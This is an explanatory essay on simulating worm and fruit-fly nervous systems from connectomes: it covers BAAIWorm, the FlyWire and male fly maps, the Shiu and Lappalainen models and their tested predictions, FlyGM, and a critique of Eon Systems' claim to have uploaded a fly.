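In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a model that builds on OpenWorm's work and adds a closed loop, in which the worm's senses drive its neurons, the neurons move its body, and the movement changes what it senses. Its parts rest on very different amounts of evidence, as Zanichelli and colleagues and OpenWorm's *DD027* describe:

| Part of the model | Source of its values |
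|---|---|
| Five neurons | Electrical recordings from real neurons of the same types |
| The other 131 neurons | Values from whichever of the five belongs to the same functional group |
| Synapses and gap junctions | The team adjusted them until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms |
| Body and 96 muscles | Anatomy, with simplified physics for the surrounding fluid |

The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. When the team removed the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' branches, the simulated worm moved forward less well. This is a weak test, because almost any working network would do worse without its connections.

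BAAIWorm also matches real brain activity only roughly. The team compared how strongly each pair of neurons was correlated in the model and in real worms, and found a mean squared error of 0.076. The model's correlations were therefore typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though it had been fitted to these data. It includes 136 neurons, less than half of the worm's nervous system, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

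Other recent models cover less of the animal. In *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, the simulated worm remembers a salt concentration and looks for it, but its body is a single point moving at constant speed. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* uses an evolutionary algorithm to tune a simulated worm's neurons and muscles so that its forward crawling matches films of real worms. Because the model was fitted to crawling, its crawling is not evidence that it would get anything else right. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, but compares their simulated responses with those Randi and colleagues measured.

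Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model works as the animal does. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) even trained a system in which the worm's connectome drives the legs of a simulated fly. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The study used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output stage to perform standard tasks. Randomly wired networks of the same size often did better. The tasks may have little to do with what worms need to do, but the result shows that a network can perform well without the worm's wiring.

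### Missing measurements, or something no computer can capture?

The simplest explanation for the delay is that nobody has collected the necessary data. Boyden and Körding argue in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025) that the existing data sets are too small for a model of the whole worm, and that they come from different animals, which makes them hard to combine. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons at once.

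Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation of any kind. OpenWorm's roadmap lists five basic software tasks that must come before most of the others. Together they would take one person about 133 hours, less than a month's work, but none had a named owner. Money alone would not be enough. The Human Brain Project received about a billion euros from the European Union in 2013 to simulate the human brain, and did not succeed.

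The other explanation is that the worm does something no computer can reproduce or, as Landgrebe and Smith would argue, something for which nobody can find the equations. The lack of an emulation after forty years is consistent with both explanations. But nothing on the list of what connectomes omit looks uncomputable. Neuropeptides, for example, drift between cells by diffusion, which computers routinely simulate.

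An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would measure the wiring, electrical properties and chemical signals in the same worms, build a model, and use it to predict how new worms respond to something it was not fitted to, such as the activation of two neurons at once. Worms differ, so even the responses of one group of real worms would predict those of another imperfectly, perhaps with a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation for the models' predictions approached 0.8 as the measurements improved, the problem would have been missing data. If it stayed at 0.5 despite better measurements, the models would be leaving out something important.

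That would not prove that the worm is uncomputable. The missing factor might be a chemical that nobody had thought to measure, and for any finite set of recordings, there is a program that can reproduce it. But if the gap persisted after researchers had checked every plausible factor, Landgrebe and Smith's view would be much more convincing.

The evidence so far favours missing data as the reason there is no complete simulation. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worms' future brain activity. These networks only learn patterns in the activity, so they are not emulations. But for one type of network, each doubling of the data cut the error by about 36%. If that trend continued, recordings from about 8,400 worms would extend accurate predictions from about 20 time steps to 180, or roughly two minutes. The trend may level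 off before then, and nobody has yet recorded that many worms.

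## Simulating the fruit fly's brain from its wiring diagram

The brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 460 times as many neurons as a roundworm's whole nervous system, but in some ways it is easier to study. Biologists know what many types of fly neuron do, and they can breed flies in which light switches a chosen type on or off. This lets them check the results of a brain simulation in living flies, one type of neuron at a time. Nobody had the wiring diagram that such a simulation needs when Dyson wrote in 2014, but researchers have since published several.

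### Making the map

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, by the neuroscientist Mineault (2026), outlines how researchers make a connectome. They stain the brain with heavy metals, slice it, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope, as White's team did with the worm. A program now traces each neuron, but it sometimes joins two neurons that only touch or breaks one into pieces, so people have to check and correct its work.

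Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, presented FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. It covers one female's 139,255 neurons and the 54.5 million synapses between them. The neurons' fibres total about 149 metres. Laboratories, central teams and volunteers spent about 33 years of human labour checking the map, or nearly half an hour per neuron at 2,000 hours a year. At the same rate, nobody could map a human brain without much better tracing software, because its 86 billion neurons would take about 20 million years.

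FlyWire still has large gaps. The software detected about 130 million synapses. The team could attach 94% of their sending sides to a traced neuron, but only 45% of their receiving sides. Most receiving sides are on fine twigs, which are often still fragments not yet joined to a neuron in the map.

The missing synapses do less damage than one might expect, because neurons usually connect through several synapses. If the map missed each synapse at random with a probability of 55%, it would miss all the synapses in a connection of 20 less than once in 100,000 cases. On average it would show nine of them, and the connection would still appear about twice as strong as one with ten synapses. Real losses are less evenly spread, because when the map misses a neuron's twig, it misses every synapse on it.

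FlyWire covers only the brain. To move its legs and wings, a fly sends signals through its neck to the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published a map of a male fly that includes both, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. An earlier version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), explains that seven electron microscopes took 13 months to produce the images. These contain 160 trillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, each eight millionths of a millimetre across. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) gives the final number of neurons and types:

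| | FlyWire | Male central nervous system |
|---|---|---|
| Published | *Nature*, October 2024 | *Cell*, September 2026 |
| Coverage | Brain | Brain and nerve cord, with the neck intact |
| Neurons | 139,255 | About 166,700 |
| Types of neuron | More than 8,400 | 11,710 |
| Human labour | 33 years | 44 years |
| Receiving sides attached to a neuron | 45% | 42% |

Maps of different flies agree well. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to types in earlier maps. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that a companion study found that the strong connections in FlyWire largely agreed with those in an earlier map of part of another female's brain. Researchers can therefore learn something about other flies from a map of one dead fly, sometimes without any simulation. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers used a map of the nerve cord to identify a group of eight neurons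 that they suspected influences the fly's escape circuit. When they switched on these neurons in living flies, the cell that triggers an escape jump became easier to excite.

### A model with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned FlyWire into a working simulation with hardly any further data. Their model has 127,400 neurons because they used an earlier version of the map, in which the optic lobes, the brain's visual areas, were only about 80% complete, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. They built and ran it in four steps:

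1. Treat every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, with the same resting voltage, threshold and time constants, taken from earlier models and recordings.
2. Use the images to predict each neuron's transmitter, the chemical it releases at its synapses. Neurons that release GABA or glutamate inhibit other cells, and all the rest excite them.
3. Make the strength of each connection equal to its number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which is the same for the whole brain.
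4. Start with every neuron silent, make some sensory neurons fire at a chosen average rate, and count the spikes everywhere else.

If V is a neuron's voltage above rest in millivolts, g is the input it is receiving, and t is the time in milliseconds, the model's equations are

dV/dt = (g − V) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

When another neuron fires, g changes 1.8 ms later by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two. It rises if the other neuron is excitatory and falls if that neuron is inhibitory. The receiving neuron fires when V reaches 7 mV, then returns to rest and cannot respond for 2.2 ms.

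Suppose a neuron makes 100 excitatory synapses onto its neighbour. One spike raises the neighbour's g by 27.5 mV, but g fades quickly and V follows it slowly. V therefore peaks at only about 4.3 mV, some 9 ms later, and the neighbour does not fire. If two such neurons fire at the same moment, their effects add up to more than 7 mV and the neighbour fires.

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 would fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The simulated fly's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but that number does not determine which of the other 127,000 neurons take part.

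When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, warns that tests like this can favour the real wiring, because modellers tune their parameters until the real wiring works, then reuse them for the shuffled versions. The shuffled versions might have done better if the parameters had been tuned for each of them. The model's predictions about particular neurons are stronger evidence, because researchers could check them in flies.

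### How many predictions held

The tests on feeding included these:

| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten types of neuron already known to respond to sugar will do so in the model | 10 of 10 |
| Switching on each of those ten types will activate MN9 | 8 of 10 |
| Switching on each of 106 types in the feeding region will, or will not, lift the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Two neurons will respond to water | 2 of 2 |
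| Silencing each of six neurons will weaken the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Silencing each of five other neurons will not weaken it | 4 of 5 |

Press reports have said the model is 95% accurate, but the overall figure in the paper is 91%, for 164 predictions about feeding and grooming. The 95% probably comes from the test of 106 cell types, in which the model predicted that 11 would make the fly lift its proboscis and 95 would not. Ten of the 11 did, and so did four of the 95, so 101 of the 106 predictions were correct.

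Most of the 106 types had no effect, which makes that score less impressive. Answering "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. The model's results for the 14 types that do lift the proboscis are more telling, because it found ten of them with only one false alarm. Its predictions outside this test were 84% accurate.

Some of the successful predictions were unexpected. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong, whereas bitter-sensing neurons suppressed it even then. Shiu and colleagues tested this by switching on each group with light while offering flies sugar water, and the flies behaved as predicted.

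The grooming tests are a fairer check of the model because the team had set its constant using sugar. Flies clean their antennae when certain neurons at the base of the antennae detect movement. Given only these sensory neurons and the brain's outputs, the model identified the relay neurons that biologists had already found. Two groups of the sensory neurons connect directly to the same relay neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, which the synapse counts alone would not show, and recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the relay neuron. This could explain the difference, but it still needs testing in flies.

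Zanichelli and colleagues report that another team used the model to work out how flies stop walking in different situations. All these behaviours depend on fairly direct routes from the senses to the muscles. A model may simulate such routes well but still be poor at anything that depends on memory or ongoing brain activity.

The wrong predictions had plausible causes. The model missed the effect of a type of neuron called Phantom, which probably works by inhibiting another neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. Since every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, there was no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which the team suspected works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they blocked a gene that these cells need to make neuropeptides, feeding was impaired, as it had been when they silenced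 the cells completely.

### Learning the missing numbers from a task

A model that treats all neurons as identical is poorly suited to vision, because a fly detects motion by comparing signals that arrive at slightly different times, and some of its neurons respond faster than others. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) therefore let each type of neuron have its own properties and used machine learning to find them.

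Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1.5 million connections. The team took the wiring from connectomes of the optic lobe and assumed that the same circuit repeats across the whole eye. This left 734 unknown numbers, two for each type of neuron and one for the strength of a synapse between each connected pair of types. The team fed the network video clips and adjusted these numbers by backpropagation until a second, smaller network could compute the picture's motion from the first network's activity. The second network received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not have detected motion by itself.

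The team trained the network without recordings from flies, so they could use recordings to test it. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Biologists know whether 32 of the neuron types respond more strongly to light or to dark, and the typical prediction of the ten versions was right for all 32. The network also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the first neurons in the fly's visual system that respond to motion in a particular direction.

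The simulation also shows how neurons detect the direction of motion. One kind of T4 neuron responds when a bright edge moves upwards. It receives fast excitation from one point in the fly's visual field and delayed inhibition from a point just above. An edge moving upwards reaches the lower point first, so the neuron responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards reaches the upper point first, so the delayed inhibition arrives at about the same time as the excitation and cancels much of it. Recordings from real flies show the same pattern of fast excitation and delayed inhibition.

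Good performance on the task did not guarantee the right mechanism. The 50 versions fell into three groups according to what this T4 neuron did:

| What the neuron preferred | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

The versions that got the direction backwards did only 0.4% worse than the correct ones, so their scores on the task hardly distinguished them. But knowing that this neuron prefers upward motion in real flies was enough to rule out the wrong versions, and the remaining versions were also right about two of the neurons that feed into it.

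Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how well a network's activity can be predicted from its wiring diagram more generally. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its wiring and its task. When a network had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between real and reconstructed activity was 0.85. With 80% of the connections it fell to 0.38, because a densely connected network can solve the same problem in many more ways. When the team also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9. This is encouraging for brain modelling, because real brains are sparsely connected and synapse counts give some idea of strength.

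The circuit repeats only approximately, not exactly as Lappalainen's network assumes. In *Imprecision in Vision*, Wernet and Silies (2026) report that visual neurons of the same type differ in which cells they connect to and how many synapses they make. They argue that these neurons may therefore do somewhat different computations, which the network cannot show.

### The algorithm for learning a smell

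Dyson said of nervous systems that "There's not an algorithm". The mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns about smells, is a good place to test this, because biologists understand the method it uses in outline. Liu describes a model of it that works roughly as follows:

1. A smell activates some of the projection neurons, which carry signals about smells into the mushroom body.
2. Each Kenyon cell, the main type of neuron there, adds up how many of its few inputs are active.
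3. Inhibition silences all but the most strongly driven Kenyon cells. In real flies, about 5 to 10% respond to a given smell.
4. The active Kenyon cells excite output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. The fly does whichever gets more support.
5. If something bad happens while the smell is present, other neurons release dopamine, which weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to the outputs that promote approach.

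A tiny version has six projection neurons and five Kenyon cells, of which only the top two stay active. Smell X activates projection neurons 1, 2 and 3, and smell Y activates 3, 5 and 6:

| Kenyon cell | Its inputs | Active inputs for X | Active inputs for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | **3** | 1 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | **2** | 1 |
| C | 1, 4, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | **2** |
| E | 3, 5, 6 | 1 | **3** |

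X therefore activates A and B, and Y activates D and E. If every synapse onto the approach neuron has a strength of 1, each smell gives it an input of 2. Suppose avoidance has a constant strength of 1, so the fly at first approaches both smells. The fly then gets an electric shock while smelling X, and the synapses from A and B weaken to 0.2. X now gives an input of 0.4, so the fly avoids it, but Y still gives 2. Although the two smells share projection neuron 3, the fly has learned to avoid X without changing its response to Y.

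A clerk could carry out these steps with pencil and paper, so they are an algorithm in Turing's sense. But the steps are not written down anywhere in the fly. Its Kenyon cells all add up their inputs at once, each responding to chemicals rather than reading instructions. Brette would say, as he does of the steam governor, that an algorithm can describe the process without the fly carrying one out. That is a reasonable use of the word "algorithm", and Dyson was right in that sense.

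The algorithm matches the fly's method as well as its result, unlike merge sort and bubble sort, which reach the same result by different methods. Each step corresponds to something biologists can measure in the fly, such as how many Kenyon cells fire or which synapses have weakened. If learning to avoid a dangerous smell counts as a small piece of intelligence, an algorithm can produce that piece in much the same way as the fly does. Other abilities, in flies or in people, may have no such description.

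Biologists do not yet know every detail of these steps. Liu simulated a version of them with FlyWire's 685 projection neurons and 5,177 Kenyon cells, and trained the model on 60 smells, one after another. Kenyon cells come in several types, and the model failed to learn when the mix of active types matched what imaging of real flies implies. Liu attributes this to something missing from the model rather than to a fault in the fly's wiring. However Liu tuned the model, it learned better when the dopamine neurons for reward and punishment kept their separate connections than when Liu mixed those connections up.

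A second example is the fly's compass, a ring of neurons that tracks the direction the fly is facing. At any moment one part of the ring is active, and this bump of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. In models of the ring, neighbouring neurons keep each other active while inhibition silences the rest, so the bump persists, and signals about turning push it one way or the other. The circuit in effect adds each turn to the previous heading. If the fly faces 350° and turns 20° clockwise, the bump moves past the starting point to 10°. Liu found that the model kept a lasting bump only with the ring's real pattern of connections, no matter how the other numbers were tuned.

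### What the wiring leaves out

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues gave Shiu's model a harder test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They applied its equations and constant, unchanged, to a different map, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a female fly. They chose 15 pathways whose role in behaviour biologists already knew. Before each test, they wrote down what would count as success.

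Seven of the 15 passed, including the responses to sugar and bitter tastes and the route from the eyes to the neuron that triggers an escape jump. Four failed, and the other four worked only in part or with changes to the model. For example, the escape neuron did not activate the motor neuron for jumping, because in real flies the two communicate largely through gap junctions, which the map does not show. When the team added a connection by hand to stand in for the gap junctions, the signal reached the motor neuron. Neurons that steer the fly seem to work partly by reducing activity in the legs on one side. The model cannot reproduce this because its legs have no activity to reduce. A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2% of the synapses onto its target.

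The model was much worse at smell. Each of two test smells activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, compared with the 5 to 10% recorded in flies. The cells that responded most strongly were nearly the same for both smells. Once started, two-thirds of the Kenyon cells kept firing even with no smell. The main cause was a group of excitatory neurons earlier in the smell pathway. In real flies, these neurons act largely through electrical connections, but the model treated all their chemical synapses as fully effective, so they and the projection neurons kept exciting each other. When the team reduced these synapses to 15% of their original strength, about 6% of the Kenyon cells responded.

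The software also predicted the wrong transmitter for an important neuron, APL, which keeps most Kenyon cells from firing. APL releases GABA, which inhibits those cells, but in the model it excited them. Correcting this mistake alone did not bring the activity down to the level seen in flies.

Once running, neither Shiu's nor Lappalainen's model can learn from experience. Minnick and colleagues added a rule like the fifth step above, which weakened the synapses of active Kenyon cells during punishment. They then compared punishment together with a smell and punishment without one, starting from an average synaptic strength of about 0.51 mV:

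| Version of the model | After punishment with the smell | After punishment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 mV | 0.18 mV |
| With the excitatory synapses reduced to 15% | 0.20 mV | 0.51 mV |

In the original version, the Kenyon cells fired all the time, so punishment weakened their synapses whether or not there was a smell. The adjusted version learned only when smell and punishment came together, as a real fly does. But the researchers had to supply the learning rule and the punishment signal, because neither arises from the wiring in their model.

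The simulation also lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger. FlyWire includes 80 endocrine neurons, which release hormones, but the simulated brain has no blood to carry the hormones and no organs to respond to them. Hunger makes a real fly more willing to eat, partly by changing how its sugar-sensing neurons respond. A modeller can imitate this by making those neurons fire faster, but the simulated fly doesn't get hungry without food or full after eating.

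These gaps support Brette's view that a wiring diagram leaves out biology that matters. They give less support to Landgrebe and Smith, who expect nobody to find the right equations. Most of the failures have an identifiable cause that researchers can measure and add to the model, and simulating taste and grooming required very little of the missing detail. Still, each model reproduces only some of the fly's circuits, and researchers have compared only a small fraction of the simulated neurons with real ones, so none of the models is an emulation of a fly.

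One way to fill the gaps is to adjust the model until it matches recordings of the whole brain. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) cites BrainTrace, a project that studied the activity of brain regions in a resting fly by training a spiking model that uses FlyWire's wiring. Matching regions is a much weaker test than matching individual neurons, because a model can get a region's average activity right while getting most of its neurons wrong.

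Training also makes it harder to tell what the fly's wiring contributes. The same paper takes a fly connectome, makes the strength of every connection adjustable, and trains the network to add numbers such as 38 and 45. Flies do not add such numbers, so a trained connectome's success at a task is not evidence that it works like a fly's brain.

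## Simulated flies that walk: what the demonstrations show

Every movement a living fly makes changes what it senses next. The simulated brains that predict a fly's responses to sugar or moving edges have no body or environment. Several teams have since connected a fly's wiring diagram to a virtual body in a closed loop. Some of the results look lifelike, and in March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. To judge such claims, we need to know how much of the movement comes from the fly's wiring and how much comes from software that people added to make the body move.

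### Bodies that walk without a fly's brain

Researchers built NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly, from X-ray scans of a real one. Its second version, from 2024, has simulated vision and smell. Hand-designed rules move its legs, and a higher-level trained network uses the senses to steer.

*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) presents another virtual fly, which has 67 body segments and can fly as well as walk. A physics program calculates how gravity, air and contact with the ground move it. The team trained the fly's controllers by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the reward was higher the more closely the virtual fly copied the movements of real flies on video. The videos contained about 64 minutes of walking and 43 seconds of flight.

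The controllers take a steering command, such as where the body should be next, and turn it into movements of the joints or wings. The team tested the flight controller on 56 real flies' paths that were not used in its training. The virtual fly's median distance from the real fly's position was 0.25 mm, less than a tenth of the fly's length. With cameras for eyes and a second network to steer, the virtual fly also learned to fly along a winding trench without hitting the walls.

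The controllers are ordinary neural networks and contain nothing from a fly's connectome. Vaxenburg compares one to "a little brain that controls the fly's movements" in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*. The controllers don't always move the body as a fly would. Real flies changed their wingbeat by up to 40 beats a second during manoeuvres, but the virtual fly changed its wingbeat by no more than about 10. Since these controllers can still produce realistic walking and flight without a connectome, a connectome model needs to do more than walk to show that its wiring matters.

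### A controller with a fly's wiring

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* (2025) introduced flyGNN, a trained network whose connections follow the FlyWire map. It can start walking, walk straight and turn. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, describe a fuller version called FlyGM, which controls Vaxenburg's virtual body as follows:

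1. A trained encoder compresses 1,253 readings, including joint angles, images from the eyes and the path the fly should follow, into 32 numbers.
2. Every sensory neuron in the network receives these 32 numbers.
3. Each neuron adds up the signals from the neurons that connect to it, weighted by the number of synapses. A small trained network then calculates the neuron's new state.
4. A trained decoder converts the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body.

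The team first trained FlyGM to imitate Vaxenburg's walking controller, then improved it by reinforcement learning. They gave the same training to three other networks and measured how far each fly's body pointed away from the intended direction:

| Network | Error walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error turning about 400° a second at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Fly's wiring | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Shuffled wiring, with the same number of connections for each neuron | 7.8° | 13.6° |
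| Completely random wiring | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

The network with the fly's wiring did best in both conditions and learned faster. This comparison is better evidence than a video of a walking fly because it tests the real wiring against alternatives. But the shuffled version's error was less than 3° larger on a straight path, so a network doesn't need a fly's wiring to walk. The advantage might also come from broad features, such as the brain's division into left and right halves, rather than from the circuits that flies use for walking. Shuffling connections only within each region of the brain would help distinguish between these explanations.

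There are other reasons to doubt that FlyGM walks as a fly does. In FlyGM, the neurons that detect smells in a real fly receive the same information about the legs as every other sensory neuron. FlyGM also treats the transmitter glutamate as exciting other neurons, while Shiu and colleagues' model treats it as inhibiting them. Jin and colleagues also tried a version that ignored synapse counts and transmitters altogether. It still did better than the networks without a fly's wiring, so training can evidently compensate for large mistakes about how the neurons work.

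### Eon's "uploaded" fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes to emulate human brains, presented its fly in a video in March 2026. The fly walks across a sandpit, stops to clean its antennae, walks on to some banana and eats. *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, who called it "a copy of a biological brain" and denied that it was an animation or a product of reinforcement learning. The chief executive described it as "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026).

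Two days after Andregg's announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model with one adjustable number, now works for Eon. The company connected his model to NeuroMechFly's body. An event in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, makes selected sensory neurons fire. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and software then converts the activity of a few neurons into commands for the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

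Most of the neurons that Eon reads are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. The work was divided roughly like this:

| Behaviour | What the brain model supplied | What other software supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Walking forwards | Activity in the neuron oDN1, which set the speed | The movements of all six legs |
| Turning | Activity in DNa01 and DNa02 | The change in the leg movements |
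| Cleaning the antennae | Activity in neurons known to trigger grooming | The movements of the forelegs |
| Feeding | Activity in the motor neuron MN9 | The movement of the feeding tube |
| Escaping | A response in escape neurons, in tests without a body | Nothing, because Eon had not added escape movements |

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's signals into coordinated movements. Eon's fly has none of these neurons and walks using NeuroMechFly's controllers, which had already learned to imitate real flies. Wissner-Gross's denial was therefore fair as a description of the brain model but misleading about the moving legs. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let us predict the car's path without simulating the engine. That is a sensible way to build a demonstration, but it means that smooth walking is mostly evidence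 about the controllers.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the whole connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if it is dusty, feed if it tastes sugar, and otherwise walk forwards. A defender of Eon could answer that signals spreading through the simulated neurons activate the right outputs, without such a script. The tests on living flies give this some support, but Shiu and colleagues did them before the model had a body, so the video adds little to that evidence.

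Andregg also wrote that the fly has "91% behavior accuracy". This figure matches the brain model's overall score in Shiu and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not measure how the virtual fly moves. The neurobiologist Alexander Bates complained in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon's technical account did not explain the figure. He also pointed out that the virtual fly does not fly, and he wanted the company to compare the fly's behaviour with real data.

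It is unclear whether Eon's fly ran in real time, because Eon's account does not include the calculation time. The 15-millisecond exchanges are measured in simulated time, and a computer could take a second or an hour to calculate each one. Andregg mentions running faster than real time only as a hope for uploaded people.

Other simulations suggest that a computer can run a fly's brain in real time, but that the body is harder. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that simulates the male fly's whole connectome using Shiu's neuron model. The simulation ran at 0.23 times real speed on a PC's main processor and 1.46 times on its graphics card. Vaxenburg and colleagues' simulation took about 69 milliseconds on one processor core to calculate 10 milliseconds of walking, and about 420 milliseconds for the same amount of flight. Running slowly does not make a virtual fly less accurate,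 because its world slows down with it, but it would be a problem for a robot, which has to keep up with the real world.

Andregg told The Verge that his team thinks the fly is conscious in a limited sense and can see. Eon fed signals from Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the visual system into the brain model, but the company says these signals are "somewhat 'decorative'" and hardly affect what the fly does, so the fly does not yet use vision to find its way.

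After experts criticised the announcement, Andregg said that uploading has different levels. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that if a partly accurate model counts as a partial upload, Shiu's model was already one before Eon gave it a body. The essay's standard for an upload is an emulator that runs an old console game on a laptop. Because the emulator reproduces the console's logic, it works even in parts of the game that its makers never tested. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is not a "full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*).

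In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that an imperfect upload could still work, because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their weights, and brains evolved to work under noisier conditions. Another reader answered that this robustness protects a brain only against errors that are independent of each other. Suppose a neuron has 100 equally strong inputs and a model gets each one wrong by about 10%. The total is off by only about 1% if the errors are random, because they mostly cancel, but it is off by 10% if every input is 10% too strong. The overactive smell neurons that Minnick and colleagues found in Shiu's model were an error of the kind that doesn't cancel.

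Eon next wants to emulate a mouse brain of about 70 million neurons within two years. Wissner-Gross argued that going from fly to mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". But Eon has not shown that a simulated brain and nerve cord can move a body by themselves, and simulating a larger brain would not solve that problem.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton and colleagues released a model they called a digital sphinx, in which a worm's connectome controls a fly's body. They had started the project some months earlier and hurried to finish it because of Eon's video.

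The team used the roundworm's 302 neurons and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. Sensors in the fly's legs and body sent 148 signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The team mixed these signals at random, regardless of what each neuron detects in a worm. They left the worm's network unchanged and trained only a decoder, an artificial network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The reward again depended on how closely the legs' movements matched those of real flies.

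The sphinx walks realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. The model therefore cannot be walking the way either animal moves.

A simplified example shows how a decoder can do this. When legs step, the sensors' signals rise and fall with each step, and so does the activity of any network they drive. Suppose one neuron's activity follows sin t and another's follows cos t, where t goes through 360° in each step. For any shift φ,

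sin(t + φ) = cos φ · sin t + sin φ · cos t

The decoder can therefore produce a rhythm with any timing by multiplying the two activities by fixed numbers and adding the results. A walking fly often moves three legs together and the other three half a step later. Half a step is a shift of 180°, so the decoder only has to multiply the first neuron's activity by −1. For a leg that should move a sixth of a step earlier, the multipliers would be about 0.5 and 0.87. This works equally well whether the two neurons come from a fly, a worm or a randomly wired network.

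Brunton and colleagues say that a random network would have worked equally well, but they do not report testing one. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study in August 2026, considered the evidence for its basic claim solid and asked for more extensive analyses. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the claim about random networks needs qualifying, since their random network did far worse than the fly's wiring on sharp turns. The wiring can thus affect how well a trained controller performs, but realistic walking alone does not show whether a controller has the fly's wiring, or whether that wiring works as it does in the animal.

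This criticism applies most directly to models with a trained decoder, such as FlyGM. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, whereas Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand and used existing controllers for walking. In either case, software outside the connectome could account for the lifelike movement. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the code for the brain model but not for the link to the body, so other researchers could not replace the fly's wiring with a random network and see what changed.

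### Flies that play video games

Soon after the male fly's connectome came out in September 2026, hobbyists had it playing games. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected it to Minecraft. Events in the game stimulate the simulated neurons, and their activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food. The Chinese technology site Huxiu explains in *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026) that such projects combine the fly's wiring with rules that people designed.

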